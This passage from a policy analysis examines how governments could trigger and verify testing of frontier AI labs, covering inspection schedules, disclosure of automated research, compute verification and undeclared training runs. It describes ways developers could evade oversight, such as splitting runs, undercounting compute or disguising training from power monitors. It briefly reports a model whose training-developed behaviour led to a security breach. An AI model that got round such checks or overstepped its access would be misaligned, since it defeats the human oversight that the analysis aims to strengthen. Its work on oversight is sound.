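The bill would allow intervention over risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, a threshold similar to California's definition of catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

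The right interval between tests depends on how fast models improve. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows about 1.7-fold every three months. At double that pace, it would grow about threefold in the same period. Quarterly testing would then leave a gap almost as large as the fourfold steps between tests in Anthropic's 2023 policy, and annual testing would be close to useless. Shortening the interval when progress sped up would be better than keeping it fixed, but officials would need to know how fast the lab was progressing.

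Whether testing on a fixed schedule caught a problem would also depend partly on luck. OpenAI traced the July breach of Hugging Face to behaviour that developed in training runs in May and June. Testers who visited at the start of April and July might have seen the trend just in time, while those who visited in mid-May and mid-August would probably have seen little on the first visit and a completed attack on the second.

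Developers can also prepare for a test if they know the date. A lab could delay a risky experiment until the testers leave, or tighten its monitoring only during their visit. Officials could reduce this problem by adding unannounced visits and asking for logs that cover the whole period since the previous visit.

### Disclosure of AI's part in AI research

Regular reports on automated research could help officials decide when to visit a lab early. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop organised by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and others, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading companies. If automation speeds up a lab's progress, test results also go out of date sooner.

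In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late October that Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, while the Super Intelligence Force was considering mandatory incident reports. The group's August blueprint details how such disclosure could work, borrowing from the reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

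Under the blueprint, each covered developer would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research. By comparison, Anthropic allows itself 30 days for its promised analyses of riskier internal models. The reports would rely on figures auditors can check, such as the share of compute used by AI systems working autonomously and the share of those systems' output that a person examines. A developer's estimate of how many researchers its AI systems are equivalent to could only supplement these figures.

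Suppose a lab reported that autonomous agents' share of its research compute had risen from 10% to 40% in one quarter, while the share of their output that staff reviewed had fallen from 20% to 5%. Together these figures would be a good reason to visit, because the lab would be relying much more on work that it checked much less, though neither figure would show that a model was dangerous. The blueprint would let the regulator conduct the examination itself or send an accredited private examiner.

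The system would depend on honest filing. The blueprint would punish knowingly false statements, protect developers that corrected errors in good faith, and never penalise a truthful disclosure by itself. That last rule should make it easier for developers to be candid, but they might still worry that an accurate report would lead to an examination. "Material change" is also open to interpretation, so the rule that uses the term could run into the same difficulty as the EU's duty to update reports.

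### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has called for safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. A government could treat a completed safety case as a trigger for testing, and send testers to check its main claims before the run resumes.

This would apply earlier than a rule about internal use, to models that no employee had yet used for real work. It also fits the Hugging Face incident, in which the trouble began during reinforcement learning. The weak point is the word "continue", because a lab that trains its models more or less constantly needs a rule for when to stop and make the case, such as a date, an amount of compute or a worrying result from monitoring. Someone outside the lab also has to judge the safety case, because otherwise it would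 be another self-assessment by the developer.

### Scheduled tests or a permanent presence

Evaluators based inside a lab do not need a trigger for each test, since they can follow a model from training into internal use. Similarly, Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear inspectors are based at the plants and can see monitoring data in real time. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes examiners modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks.

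So far, AI labs have given outside evaluators access voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside frontier labs (Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). Anthropic pledged to host them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic has since given a METR team access much like an employee's, while OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors are narrower. These evaluators do not work for a government, and a lab that made no pledge has no reason to expect such evaluators.

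A permanent team has a better chance of noticing a slow change. An evaluator who had been at OpenAI throughout the summer of 2026 might have connected the behaviour one team noticed in May with the security problem of early July, though OpenAI's own staff did not make that connection. Permanent staff would also learn how the company works, which Rein had to do in three weeks.

A permanent presence costs much more. A team that visits each lab four times a year, for three weeks at a time, could cover four labs in 48 working weeks if it needed no time to prepare or write reports. Covering the same four labs permanently would take four teams. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, over five times its 2026 budget. That would make a permanent presence at a few labs more realistic, but the government would still be competing with the labs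 for the same experts.

A permanent team is at greater risk of capture than visiting examiners, meaning that it could come to share the interests of the company it examines. Its members would work beside the company's staff every day, depend on them for help and perhaps hope to be hired by the company. The blueprint would rotate both government and private examiners, restrict moves between examiners and labs, and limit how much of a private examiner's income could come from one developer. Fees would go through a fund that the regulator controlled. Anthropic's bill appears less strict. It would let labs pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, an arrangement that Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticised as a conflict of interest. Evaluators could not be paid more for a favourable result, but those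 who wanted more work from the lab would still have a reason to please it.

Rotating examiners among labs makes secrets harder to keep, because an examiner who moves from one lab to its rival knows about both. However, examiners who work on the lab's own machines do not need to take away copies of the weights or logs. Scheduled testers see less of a lab's methods, but the lab has to grant access again for each visit, probably to some of the same confidential material.

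Private evaluators could make up for some of the government's limited capacity. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that the government could maintain enough expertise but probably not enough staff to examine every developer continuously. The group would start with government examiners alone and add private ones only in fields where the regulator had certified that enough qualified firms existed. Officials would always do some examinations themselves so that they could judge the quality of the private ones. The group concedes that a healthy market of such firms does not yet exist and may never develop.

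Given CAISI's current size, it is probably practical to test every lab above a compute threshold on a minimum schedule and keep a permanent team only at labs whose models do much of their research. Those labs change fastest between visits and have the most material for an outside examiner to read.

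## How would a government learn of a training run that nobody reported?

Compute thresholds, EU notices and capability reports all depend on developers giving accurate information, and examiners can only visit labs that officials know about. Officials therefore need ways to check declared figures and to find undeclared training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that undeclared work could take place in a data centre that officials know about or in a hidden one. Sensors and records can help with a known data centre, but finding a hidden one is closer to intelligence work.

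### Checking a declared figure

A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware or from the size of its model and data, and a large gap between the two estimates would suggest a false report. To let a regulator check the inputs, Erben and colleagues want developers to keep records of:

- the chips used in each phase of training
- the utilisation rates they measured
- the method and assumptions behind each estimate
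- the length of training
- the model's architecture, including how many parameters are active for each token

They would set the official figure at the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which is closer to the smaller one. The choice of mean could decide whether a rule applies. If the estimates were 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the harmonic mean would be about 9.3 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, while the ordinary average would be 1.05 × 10^25, just over it.

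Officials could make a third estimate from electricity use. The EU AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million chip-hours. If each chip drew one kilowatt, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run used about 31 gigawatt-hours. A developer that declared only 9 × 10^24 FLOP for this run would have to explain why it used about four times as much electricity as that much compute needs. It could answer that the rest went to experiments, which do not count, so officials would also need records that link the electricity to particular jobs.

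An operator determined to cheat could get around this check, because the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the data and the clock speed, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these effects on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. The upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work. Electricity records alone would probably catch only careless false reports.

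Officials could also use a model's test scores to estimate how much compute went into training it. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that supposedly fall well below the threshold. But reinforcement learning and distillation can raise scores without much compute, so a surprisingly high score would justify questions but wouldn't prove that the developer lied.

Cloud companies are a better source because they do not depend on the developer's account. They already record which chips a customer rents, how those chips are connected and for how long, if only to send the bill. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each for 60 days, and officials assume 40% utilisation:

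20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

The customer could have trained a model well above the EU threshold, but almost certainly not one above 10^26 operations. The bill would not show whether the compute went into one model or twenty. The check is also weaker when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group.

### Verifying a run from weight snapshots

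*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, proposes a more thorough system that would check declared training runs and expose undeclared ones.

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each advanced chip, starting at the factory.
2. Firmware, the software built into the chip, pauses it at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the firmware records a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that copy.
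3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its settings, the order of the data and a series of checkpoints.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer provides the transcript of the run that produced the snapshot. On a small cluster that both sides trust, they re-run a few short segments and check that each one ends close to the next saved checkpoint.
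6. If the transcript holds up, the inspectors use it to work out the training compute, examine the data or test the model.

Re-running only some segments keeps the cost down, and the inspectors never have to see the developer's raw data.

The number of inspections depends on the size of the run. In Shavit's example, a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 4,030 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen chip has a 4% chance of having taken part. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. The chance that one inspection finds evidence is therefore:

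0.0403 × 0.95 ≈ 3.8%

After 60 inspections, the chance that all of them missed the run is 0.962^60, or about 10%. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they use fewer chips.

| Size of the run | Inspections a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year if the owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | About 77,000 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | About 6,000 |

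These figures give a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end, if it reaches at least twice the legal limit. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could look for runs of 10^25 FLOP across the world's chips, compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 inspectors in 2021.

Shavit acknowledged several gaps in the scheme. The firmware could not reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so owners would have to keep some chips outside the system. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. Most importantly, nobody had a proven way to detect a forged transcript. Shavit built on a method called proof-of-learning, but *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) had already shown that cheaters could forge its records with little computation.

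Later work has made forgery harder. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) has the developer commit in advance to the random numbers used in training. It also lets an inspector test whether a particular item was in the training data, because a model briefly memorizes data it has just seen. These methods caught every attack known from the proof-of-learning research, though a future cheat would presumably try something new. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a chained record in which each training step must start from the weights the previous step produced, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a training run that it describes as fully auditable.

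Reinforcement learning is still a problem. Shavit suggested that developers commit to their training data before a run begins, so that they could not invent a matching history afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of the data during the run, so developers cannot commit to that data in advance. This gap matters more now than in 2023 because labs use much more reinforcement learning.

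Re-running also requires access to the developer's code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that in some futures such code could be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. A domestic regulator inspecting a private lab would face a milder version of this secrecy problem. Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the technology for Shavit's full scheme did not yet exist.

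### Hidden training in a known data centre

Officials who know where a data centre is could compare the activity there with what its owner has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one approach, which is to record a hash and a timestamp for all data that enters or leaves the building. The owner would later have to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic.

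Power use can also reveal training. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together and then exchange results, and their power use falls during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulations to test whether the cycle could be detected by a meter on a building's power supply. With five minutes of readings per run, the method detected at least 96% of runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them.

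They also tested eight disguises. The best one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still revealed at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. A lab might pay that for a small run, but for a frontier run it could double or triple the largest cost of the project.

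False alarms would be manageable if each test covered a full day. The five-minute test has a 1% false-alarm rate, which would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. The full-day test has a rate of 0.1%, so a regulator watching 100 sites would get about one every ten days. But these results come from simulated power data, not a real data centre, and other kinds of computing might produce the regular rhythm that the meter detects.

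*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a chip's electric current can reveal hidden training, using real hardware but only one chip and a small model. Kimpson recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, then looked for anything that differed. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among that work, usually within three seconds. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the inspector made the first recording, training could become part of the monitor's baseline, and the monitor could then miss it. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and put sensors on many chips.

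### Data centres that nobody has declared

A frontier training run needs many specialised chips, and few factories can make them. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen capable plants worldwide in 2023. Governments already track some chip shipments to enforce export controls, and requiring sellers to report large sales would help officials identify who owns the biggest clusters. Erben and colleagues suggest also using public announcements, such as Meta's statement that it was buying 350,000 H100 chips, and compulsory reports from cluster owners.

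President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, about the size of the 100,000-chip example used earlier. At one-third utilisation, a cluster half that size could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 70 days, so a government that wanted to catch every such run would need a lower reporting threshold.

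Satellite images could help find clusters that officials do not know about. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need roughly 100 megawatts of power, and the building, cooling equipment and electrical connections for that are hard to hide. Officials could compare the images with grid records and chip sales and ask about any large undeclared site. But the images do not show what the chips are doing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from scientific simulation or financial modelling. A domestic lab probably could not hide a frontier cluster for long, but it could more easily hide what it was training there. Erben and colleagues would reserve this kind of monitoring for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud, because it is intrusive.

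A map of chip owners would not show labs that rent their chips. To find those labs, governments could require cloud companies to identify large customers, much as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. The companies could record who ultimately owns each customer and what the customer wants the compute for, and alert officials when an order is large enough for a frontier run.

### Whistleblowers

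A large run involves engineers, data-centre staff and often employees of a cloud company. Any of them could tell a regulator that the run exists or that the declared figure is false. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now, unlike most of the technical methods, but they cannot say how well they would work. That would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they were to the lab.

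Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower law, which protects people who report breaches of EU rules, to breaches of the Act. This helps only if the lab has broken a rule. If an employee reveals a huge training run at a lab that markets nothing, the lab may have had no duty to report it, which would leave the employee's protection in doubt. Requiring every lab above a compute threshold to report its training runs, whether or not it sells anything, would therefore also make whistleblowing more useful.

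### Who can use these methods now

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of the bodies discussed here, because it can demand documents from developers and classify a model without a notice. Its powers over cloud companies are much weaker. Erben and colleagues doubt that the EU could easily compel them to report, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud company to confirm the figures they declare.

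In the United States, the Biden order required cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their services, and to report that training to the Commerce Department. That requirement and the one to report large clusters ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CAISI and UK AISI rely on developers' consent and have no power to search for undeclared runs. Intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres without consent, but Baker and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to verify what the agencies find.

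### How a run could escape notice

A lab could split a run across several sites or cloud companies so that each one sees only a medium-sized customer. Cloud reports would reveal this only if one regulator received all of them and could link customers with the same owner. Weight snapshots would also help, because chips at different sites would hold parts of the same model. To catch companies that pooled their chips, inspectors would have to treat all the owners as one, which would require many more inspections. For a run of about 10^26 FLOP, the table above shows the number rising from 60 a year for one owner of 100,000 chips to about 6,000 for owners with 10 million chips between them.

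A lab could also start from another company's model and report only the compute it added. Shavit would require every run to begin from random weights that inspectors could regenerate, which would also stop a lab from reporting one long run as several short ones. That rule now looks too strict, since many developers legitimately build on existing models. A more practical rule would make the developer name the original model and add its compute to the total, and inspectors could use snapshots to check the answer. If the lab trained only on the other model's outputs, the snapshots would show no copied weights, and officials would have to rely on test scores or a whistleblower.

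Finally, a lab could report every run but count only part of the compute. In reinforcement learning, a model uses about two operations per parameter to generate each token, and training on that token takes about six more. A lab that counted only the training would leave out a quarter of its reinforcement learning compute. If it used 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the true total would be 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25, but the lab would report about 9.8 × 10^24.

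Erben and colleagues would also count computation used to produce training material that depends on the model's current state, which includes the generated attempts. A regulator that adopted this rule could apply it to the developer's records without having to prove that anyone had lied. Whistleblowers are less likely to expose narrow counting, because the staff who produced the figure may believe it is right.

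## What would each trigger reveal about a lab that releases nothing?

A lab can avoid a government test by never offering anyone a model. It can do this without hiding a data centre or falsifying its records, and it can still announce itself, name its investors and describe its goal. Safe Superintelligence set out to work this way, at least until it reached its goal, so what outsiders know about it is a useful starting point for examining the six triggers.

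### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. *Superintelligence is within reach*, its founding statement, describes a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A superintelligence is an AI system that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. The founders planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and argued that working without product cycles would free them from short-term commercial pressure. Having no launch dates is an advantage, since testers elsewhere complain that these dates leave them only days to work, but it also means there is no obvious moment to call testers in.

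Public figures for the company's resources are approximate. Sutskever said in November 2025 that it had raised $3 billion. Nvidia invested in July 2026, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put that investment at about $5 billion. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cited The Economist for a total of $8 billion, which is about the sum of those two figures. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gave a total of more than $7 billion and a valuation of $32 billion. Globes reported that the company had hired just over 50 people.

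The company's compute is harder to estimate. Nvidia (2026) announced that access to its Vera Rubin systems would let the company increase its compute "by an order of magnitude", or about tenfold, but gave no number of chips. Officials could not tell from this whether the company was near any threshold, only that it would soon have much more compute. If it could previously complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in three months, it would soon be able to complete one of 10^26 in the same time, moving from the EU's threshold to the American one.

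Nvidia also said it had obtained "rare access" to the company's closely guarded research before the deal. So the company will let an outsider see unreleased work when the outsider can offer money and chips. CAISI and UK AISI can offer neither, and they cannot demand access.

Sutskever has become less committed to the original plan. In November 2025, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the company still meant to go straight to superintelligence, and he answered "Maybe". He said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because there was value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people could see it. He now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. He also expected governments and the public to want to act once AI became visibly powerful. If he is right about that, a lab that shows nothing also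 avoids some of the pressure that would lead officials to examine it.

Even under the original plan, Sutskever imagined a gradual release. The release trigger would therefore fire eventually, but the first model that officials tested might be the most powerful one the company had built.

The company's position at the end of 2026 is unclear. The July announcement with Nvidia repeated the straight-shot description. A month later, Globes reported that one of the investors, Gavin Baker of Atreides, had said the company intended to launch its first language model within days, and that some experts believed people close to Sutskever were already testing it. There is no clear public report that the model launched. Singh's October article named a product from another new lab, Thinking Machines, but none from Safe Superintelligence.

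If the rumours that outsiders tested the model early were true, the release trigger had already fired. Unless a rule requires the lab to report when it first gives outsiders access, officials might learn of it from the press, as the public did.

The company has no publicly known contact with a government testing body. The founding statement, the Nvidia announcement and the press reports about the company do not mention CAISI or UK AISI. Any contact could have been confidential, particularly since CAISI no longer publishes its assessments.

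### An imaginary lab

Too little is known about Safe Superintelligence to work out when each trigger would fire, so this section uses an invented lab with 50 researchers, no revenue, and 100,000 chips like those in the earlier examples, running at one-third utilisation. The lab pre-trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, including the compute needed to generate the model's attempts. Staff use the finished model for their research, and the lab never gives it to anyone else.

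| Day | Total training compute (FLOP) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Pre-training starts |
| 3.5 | 10^25 | The model passes the EU threshold |
| 14 | 4 × 10^25 | Two weeks have passed since the start |
| 35 | 10^26 | The model passes the usual American threshold |
| 56 | 1.6 × 10^26 | The model is just over halfway through pre-training |
| 104 | 3 × 10^26 | Pre-training ends |
| 115 | 3.3 × 10^26 | Reinforcement learning ends and staff start using the model |

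Such a lab is financially plausible. The pre-training run takes 250 million chip-hours, which would cost about $500 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Safe Superintelligence has reportedly raised about 16 times that amount.

The next table assumes that a government has adopted each trigger in turn and that the trigger covers labs that sell nothing. The EU's duty to notify may not cover them. For checkpoints, the table uses a test at each fourfold increase in compute, as in Anthropic's 2023 policy, and a last test after training. For capability, it assumes that the lab first tests the model's hacking ability on day 120 and finds that the model has crossed a threshold.

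| Trigger | When it fires | Who must speak first | What officials learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Never | The lab | Nothing | Everything, including the model's existence |
| Compute | By day 14, and earlier if the lab settled its plan earlier | The lab, or a company that supplies its compute | That the run exists, how large it is and perhaps when it will end | What the model can do and what it is for |
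| Checkpoint | Days 3.5, 14, 56 and 115 | Officials, if they know about the run | The least that the model can do on each date | What later training will add |
| Capability | Day 120 | The lab | That the model has a dangerous ability the lab looked for | Abilities the lab did not look for |
| Internal use | Between day 115 and about day 132, depending on the rule | The lab | Who uses the model, what it may do and who monitors it | Abilities that the lab's own work does not call on |
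| Schedule | Every three months | Officials, if they know about the lab | The state of the models and controls during the visit | Much of what happens between visits |

Most of the triggers depend on the lab reporting to the government first. Officials can start checkpoint tests and scheduled visits themselves, but only if they already know where to go. Compute is the exception, because a cloud company or chip seller also knows that someone has obtained 100,000 chips and can report it if the lab does not. Similarly, anyone who read Nvidia's announcement learned that Safe Superintelligence, a company with no products, was about to get far more compute.

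### What officials would know, and when

#### The size of the run

The usefulness of a compute notice depends on how the lab calculates the figure. If the lab works from its chips, officials can see that the run will last 104 days and plan a test for the end of it. If it works from the model's size and training data, they learn how large the model is but would have to ask when it will be ready.

Neither version would show whether the model is any good. Two labs could each report 3 × 10^26 FLOP when one is building the best model in the world and the other has a flawed design and will discard the result. Officials could only guess from the performance of other models trained with similar compute, and the guess would be least reliable for a lab trying something new, as Sutskever says his company is.

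#### The least that the model can do

Checkpoint tests would improve on that guess, but the last one before pre-training ends could still mislead. With Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer, a clean result on day 56 would comfortably cover the rest of pre-training.

Reinforcement learning might not fit inside the buffer. On Epoch AI's rough tenfold estimate, the finished model would perform like one trained with 3 × 10^27 FLOP in the older way, against 1.6 × 10^26 for the checkpoint:

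(3 × 10^27) ÷ (1.6 × 10^26) ≈ 19

The model could end up the equivalent of 19 times further along than the checkpoint officials tested, about three times more than the buffer allows. The tenfold figure may be too high for this lab, whose reinforcement learning uses only a tenth as much compute as its pre-training. Officials would not know that in advance, so the table includes a test on day 115.

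It would also help to test during reinforcement learning, when the trouble behind the Hugging Face breach began. In the imaginary lab, this stage lasts only about ten days, and none of the triggers in the table is sure to fire during it. A quarterly visit would have about an 11% chance of starting in that period.

#### What the lab chose to measure

A capability report on day 120 would reveal that the model is good at hacking. It would contain nothing about biological weapons if the lab had no biologists and never ran those tests. A lab with 50 staff might well measure only what its own research needs.

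The absence of a report is even harder to interpret, because the model might be harmless, the lab might not have tested it, or the lab might have found something and kept quiet. Officials who rely on capability reports alone cannot tell which is true. They would also have had no reason to think about the imaginary lab before day 120.

#### How the lab behaves

Officials could learn things from a report on internal use that no test of the weights would show, such as whether agents can start training runs without a person's approval. But when they received the report would depend heavily on how the rule defined wide use.

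Under the limit used earlier as an illustration, wide use begins once running the model has taken 1% as much compute as training it, which here is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Assume that the model needs about 10^12 FLOP per token, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B. If the 50 researchers each use 10 million tokens a day, together they use 5 × 10^20 FLOP a day, and the lab would take about 18 years to reach the limit. If the lab gives half of its chips to research agents on day 130, the agents use 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day at the same utilisation and pass the limit in a little over two days. Running a model is often less efficient than training it, but even at half the utilisation the agents would take less than five days.

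So only the agents would trigger the limit. That seems acceptable if the main worry is automated research, because the lab would report soon after its agents took over much of the work. A rule that applied as soon as anyone used the model for real work would take effect on day 115 and also cover misuse by staff.

#### The state of the lab on a given day

Quarterly visits would always catch part of the 115 days of training, and about a quarter of the time two visits would start within that period. An annual visit would have about a 31% chance of starting within it. Testers would see a weak checkpoint and a training plan on day 10, and a nearly finished model on day 110. A visit on day 10 would still be worthwhile if the testers asked about the plan, because they could then use it to choose the date of the next visit.

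### Combining the triggers

A compute notice identifies a training run, and a checkpoint test measures the model, so a government could combine them by requiring labs to report planned runs and giving officials the right to examine named checkpoints of each reported run. Whether this worked would depend on how much warning officials had. If they need four weeks to prepare an evaluation, the date of the notice determines how much training the model has had before they can test it.

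| Notice arrives | Officials are ready | Share of pre-training already done |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days before training | Day 0 | None |
| Day 14 | Day 42 | 40% |
| Day 35, when the model passes 10^26 | Day 63 | 60% |

A notice before training is clearly best, but even the latest of these triggers would give officials 52 days before reinforcement learning ends. If the lab had to wait for them, officials could test the finished model before staff started using it. The lab could reasonably object to leaving a $500 million model idle. Letting it go ahead after a short fixed period would limit the cost, much as the proposed American AI Security Act would let developers proceed if the government missed its deadline.

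Testing each model three times (on day 56, at the end of pre-training and after reinforcement learning) would mean 42 to 48 tests a year if the government tested only models trained with more than one-tenth of the largest run's compute. CAISI had completed about that many tests in total by May 2026.

The combination would also make a lab's silence easier to interpret. Suppose officials know from a notice that pre-training should have ended on day 104, and by day 150 the lab has reported no capability results. They can then ask whether the lab has tested the model, and treat a vague answer as a reason to visit. Without the notice, they would not have known to ask.

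Reports can also contradict each other. If the lab claims that its model is far below the threshold for automated research but also reports that agents use half of its chips for research, it would need to explain the discrepancy. It might have a good reason, such as agents running large numbers of simple experiments, but officials would know to check the claim about the model first.

#### A shared measure of progress

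OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests using capability thresholds to decide which models need a closer look. Developers would agree on the thresholds and go beyond each one only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between four equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. For the first threshold, it would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

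Perplexity would suit checkpoint tests well. A raw pre-trained model already predicts text, so testers would not have to teach it to follow instructions first. Scaling laws also forecast perplexity much better than they forecast dangerous skills. If the imaginary lab's model had a much lower perplexity on day 56 than others trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the lab would probably have found a better method, which compute alone would not show, and officials could move the lab up the queue.

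A perplexity test would have several problems. A model that has seen the test text in training will score too well, so the text would have to be new and secret. Labs divide text into tokens differently, so a regulator would have to convert the scores to a common unit, such as uncertainty per character. Perplexity also largely misses what reinforcement learning adds. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes OpenAI's published figures as those of its base models, meaning models before post-training. Low perplexity is also only weak evidence about any particular danger, such as help with a weapon.

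OpenAI has a commercial interest in shared standards. In September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it complains that it does not know whether other labs work to comparable standards. This is especially hard to know about a lab that publishes nothing. But OpenAI does not say in its statement who would measure other labs' models or how the thresholds would apply to a lab that had not joined. A government could fill this gap by requiring the measurement from every lab that gives a compute notice.

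#### If the notice never comes

These combinations all depend on officials knowing about the run. If the lab does not report it, they will not request checkpoints, ask about internal use or schedule a visit. A second source would make this less likely. Suppose that a lab would fail to report one run in five and its cloud company one in four. If the failures were unrelated, officials would miss only one run in twenty:

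0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

In practice, the failures may well be related. Nvidia both supplies Safe Superintelligence and invests in it, and a cloud company with a stake in its customer could have similar reasons to protect the customer's secrets. A law requiring suppliers to report large orders, and penalizing them if they don't, would make the second source more independent.

### What a small lab would escape

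Singh, again citing The Economist, reports that founders set up 29 new research labs, or "neolabs", in two years and raised a total of $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial offering, so at least 19 had none. Release-based testing would not reach those labs unless they gave a model to outsiders in some other way.

A compute threshold would cover some of them. At the same assumed rental price, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost only about $17 million. But a lab could do interesting work with much less compute. Suppose a second imaginary lab trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the first lab's pre-training run. It could finish in three weeks on 5,000 chips for about $5 million. Its cluster would have a peak of 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, a twentieth of the size that companies had to report under Biden's order.

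Under the rules discussed above, officials would learn nothing about the lab. It would owe no compute notice, so nobody would ask for a checkpoint or put it on the list for visits. California's and New York's rules on internal use start at 10^26 operations. A capability trigger could still apply, but only if the law required developers of every size to test for dangerous abilities, which would burden universities and thousands of small firms.

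How much this matters depends on what a model of that size can do. If better algorithms keep doubling effective compute every nine months, the small lab's model would match one trained three years earlier with sixteen times the compute, or about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is slightly more than was used to train Llama 3.1 405B. In late 2026 such a model would be years behind the frontier, and officials would probably be right to ignore it.

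The estimate assumes that the lab's methods are about as good as other labs'. Sutskever argued to Patel that a company doing something different can prove its idea without the largest possible scale. He also expected the current approach to improve for some time and then "peter out". If a small lab found a much better method, its model could be more capable than one would expect from its compute, and a compute filter would miss it.

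Patel doubted that a lab with many ideas and less compute than its rivals could tell which ones would hold up. That doubt is somewhat reassuring for regulators, because a lab that finds something promising has a strong reason to train a larger version. When Sutskever announced the Nvidia deal, he said that his company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". A lab that scales up will eventually cross the threshold and owe a notice. Officials would miss the discovery but could still examine the larger model, though that would be too late if the small one was already dangerous.

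Models that keep learning could weaken even that safeguard. Sutskever compared a superintelligence to an eager student who learns jobs after starting them, so that deployment includes a period of trial and error. Globes reported speculation that Safe Superintelligence had found a way for a model to update its weights while reading a document. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. If the method works, the model would have no final version to test, and the total compute it used while learning might stay small.

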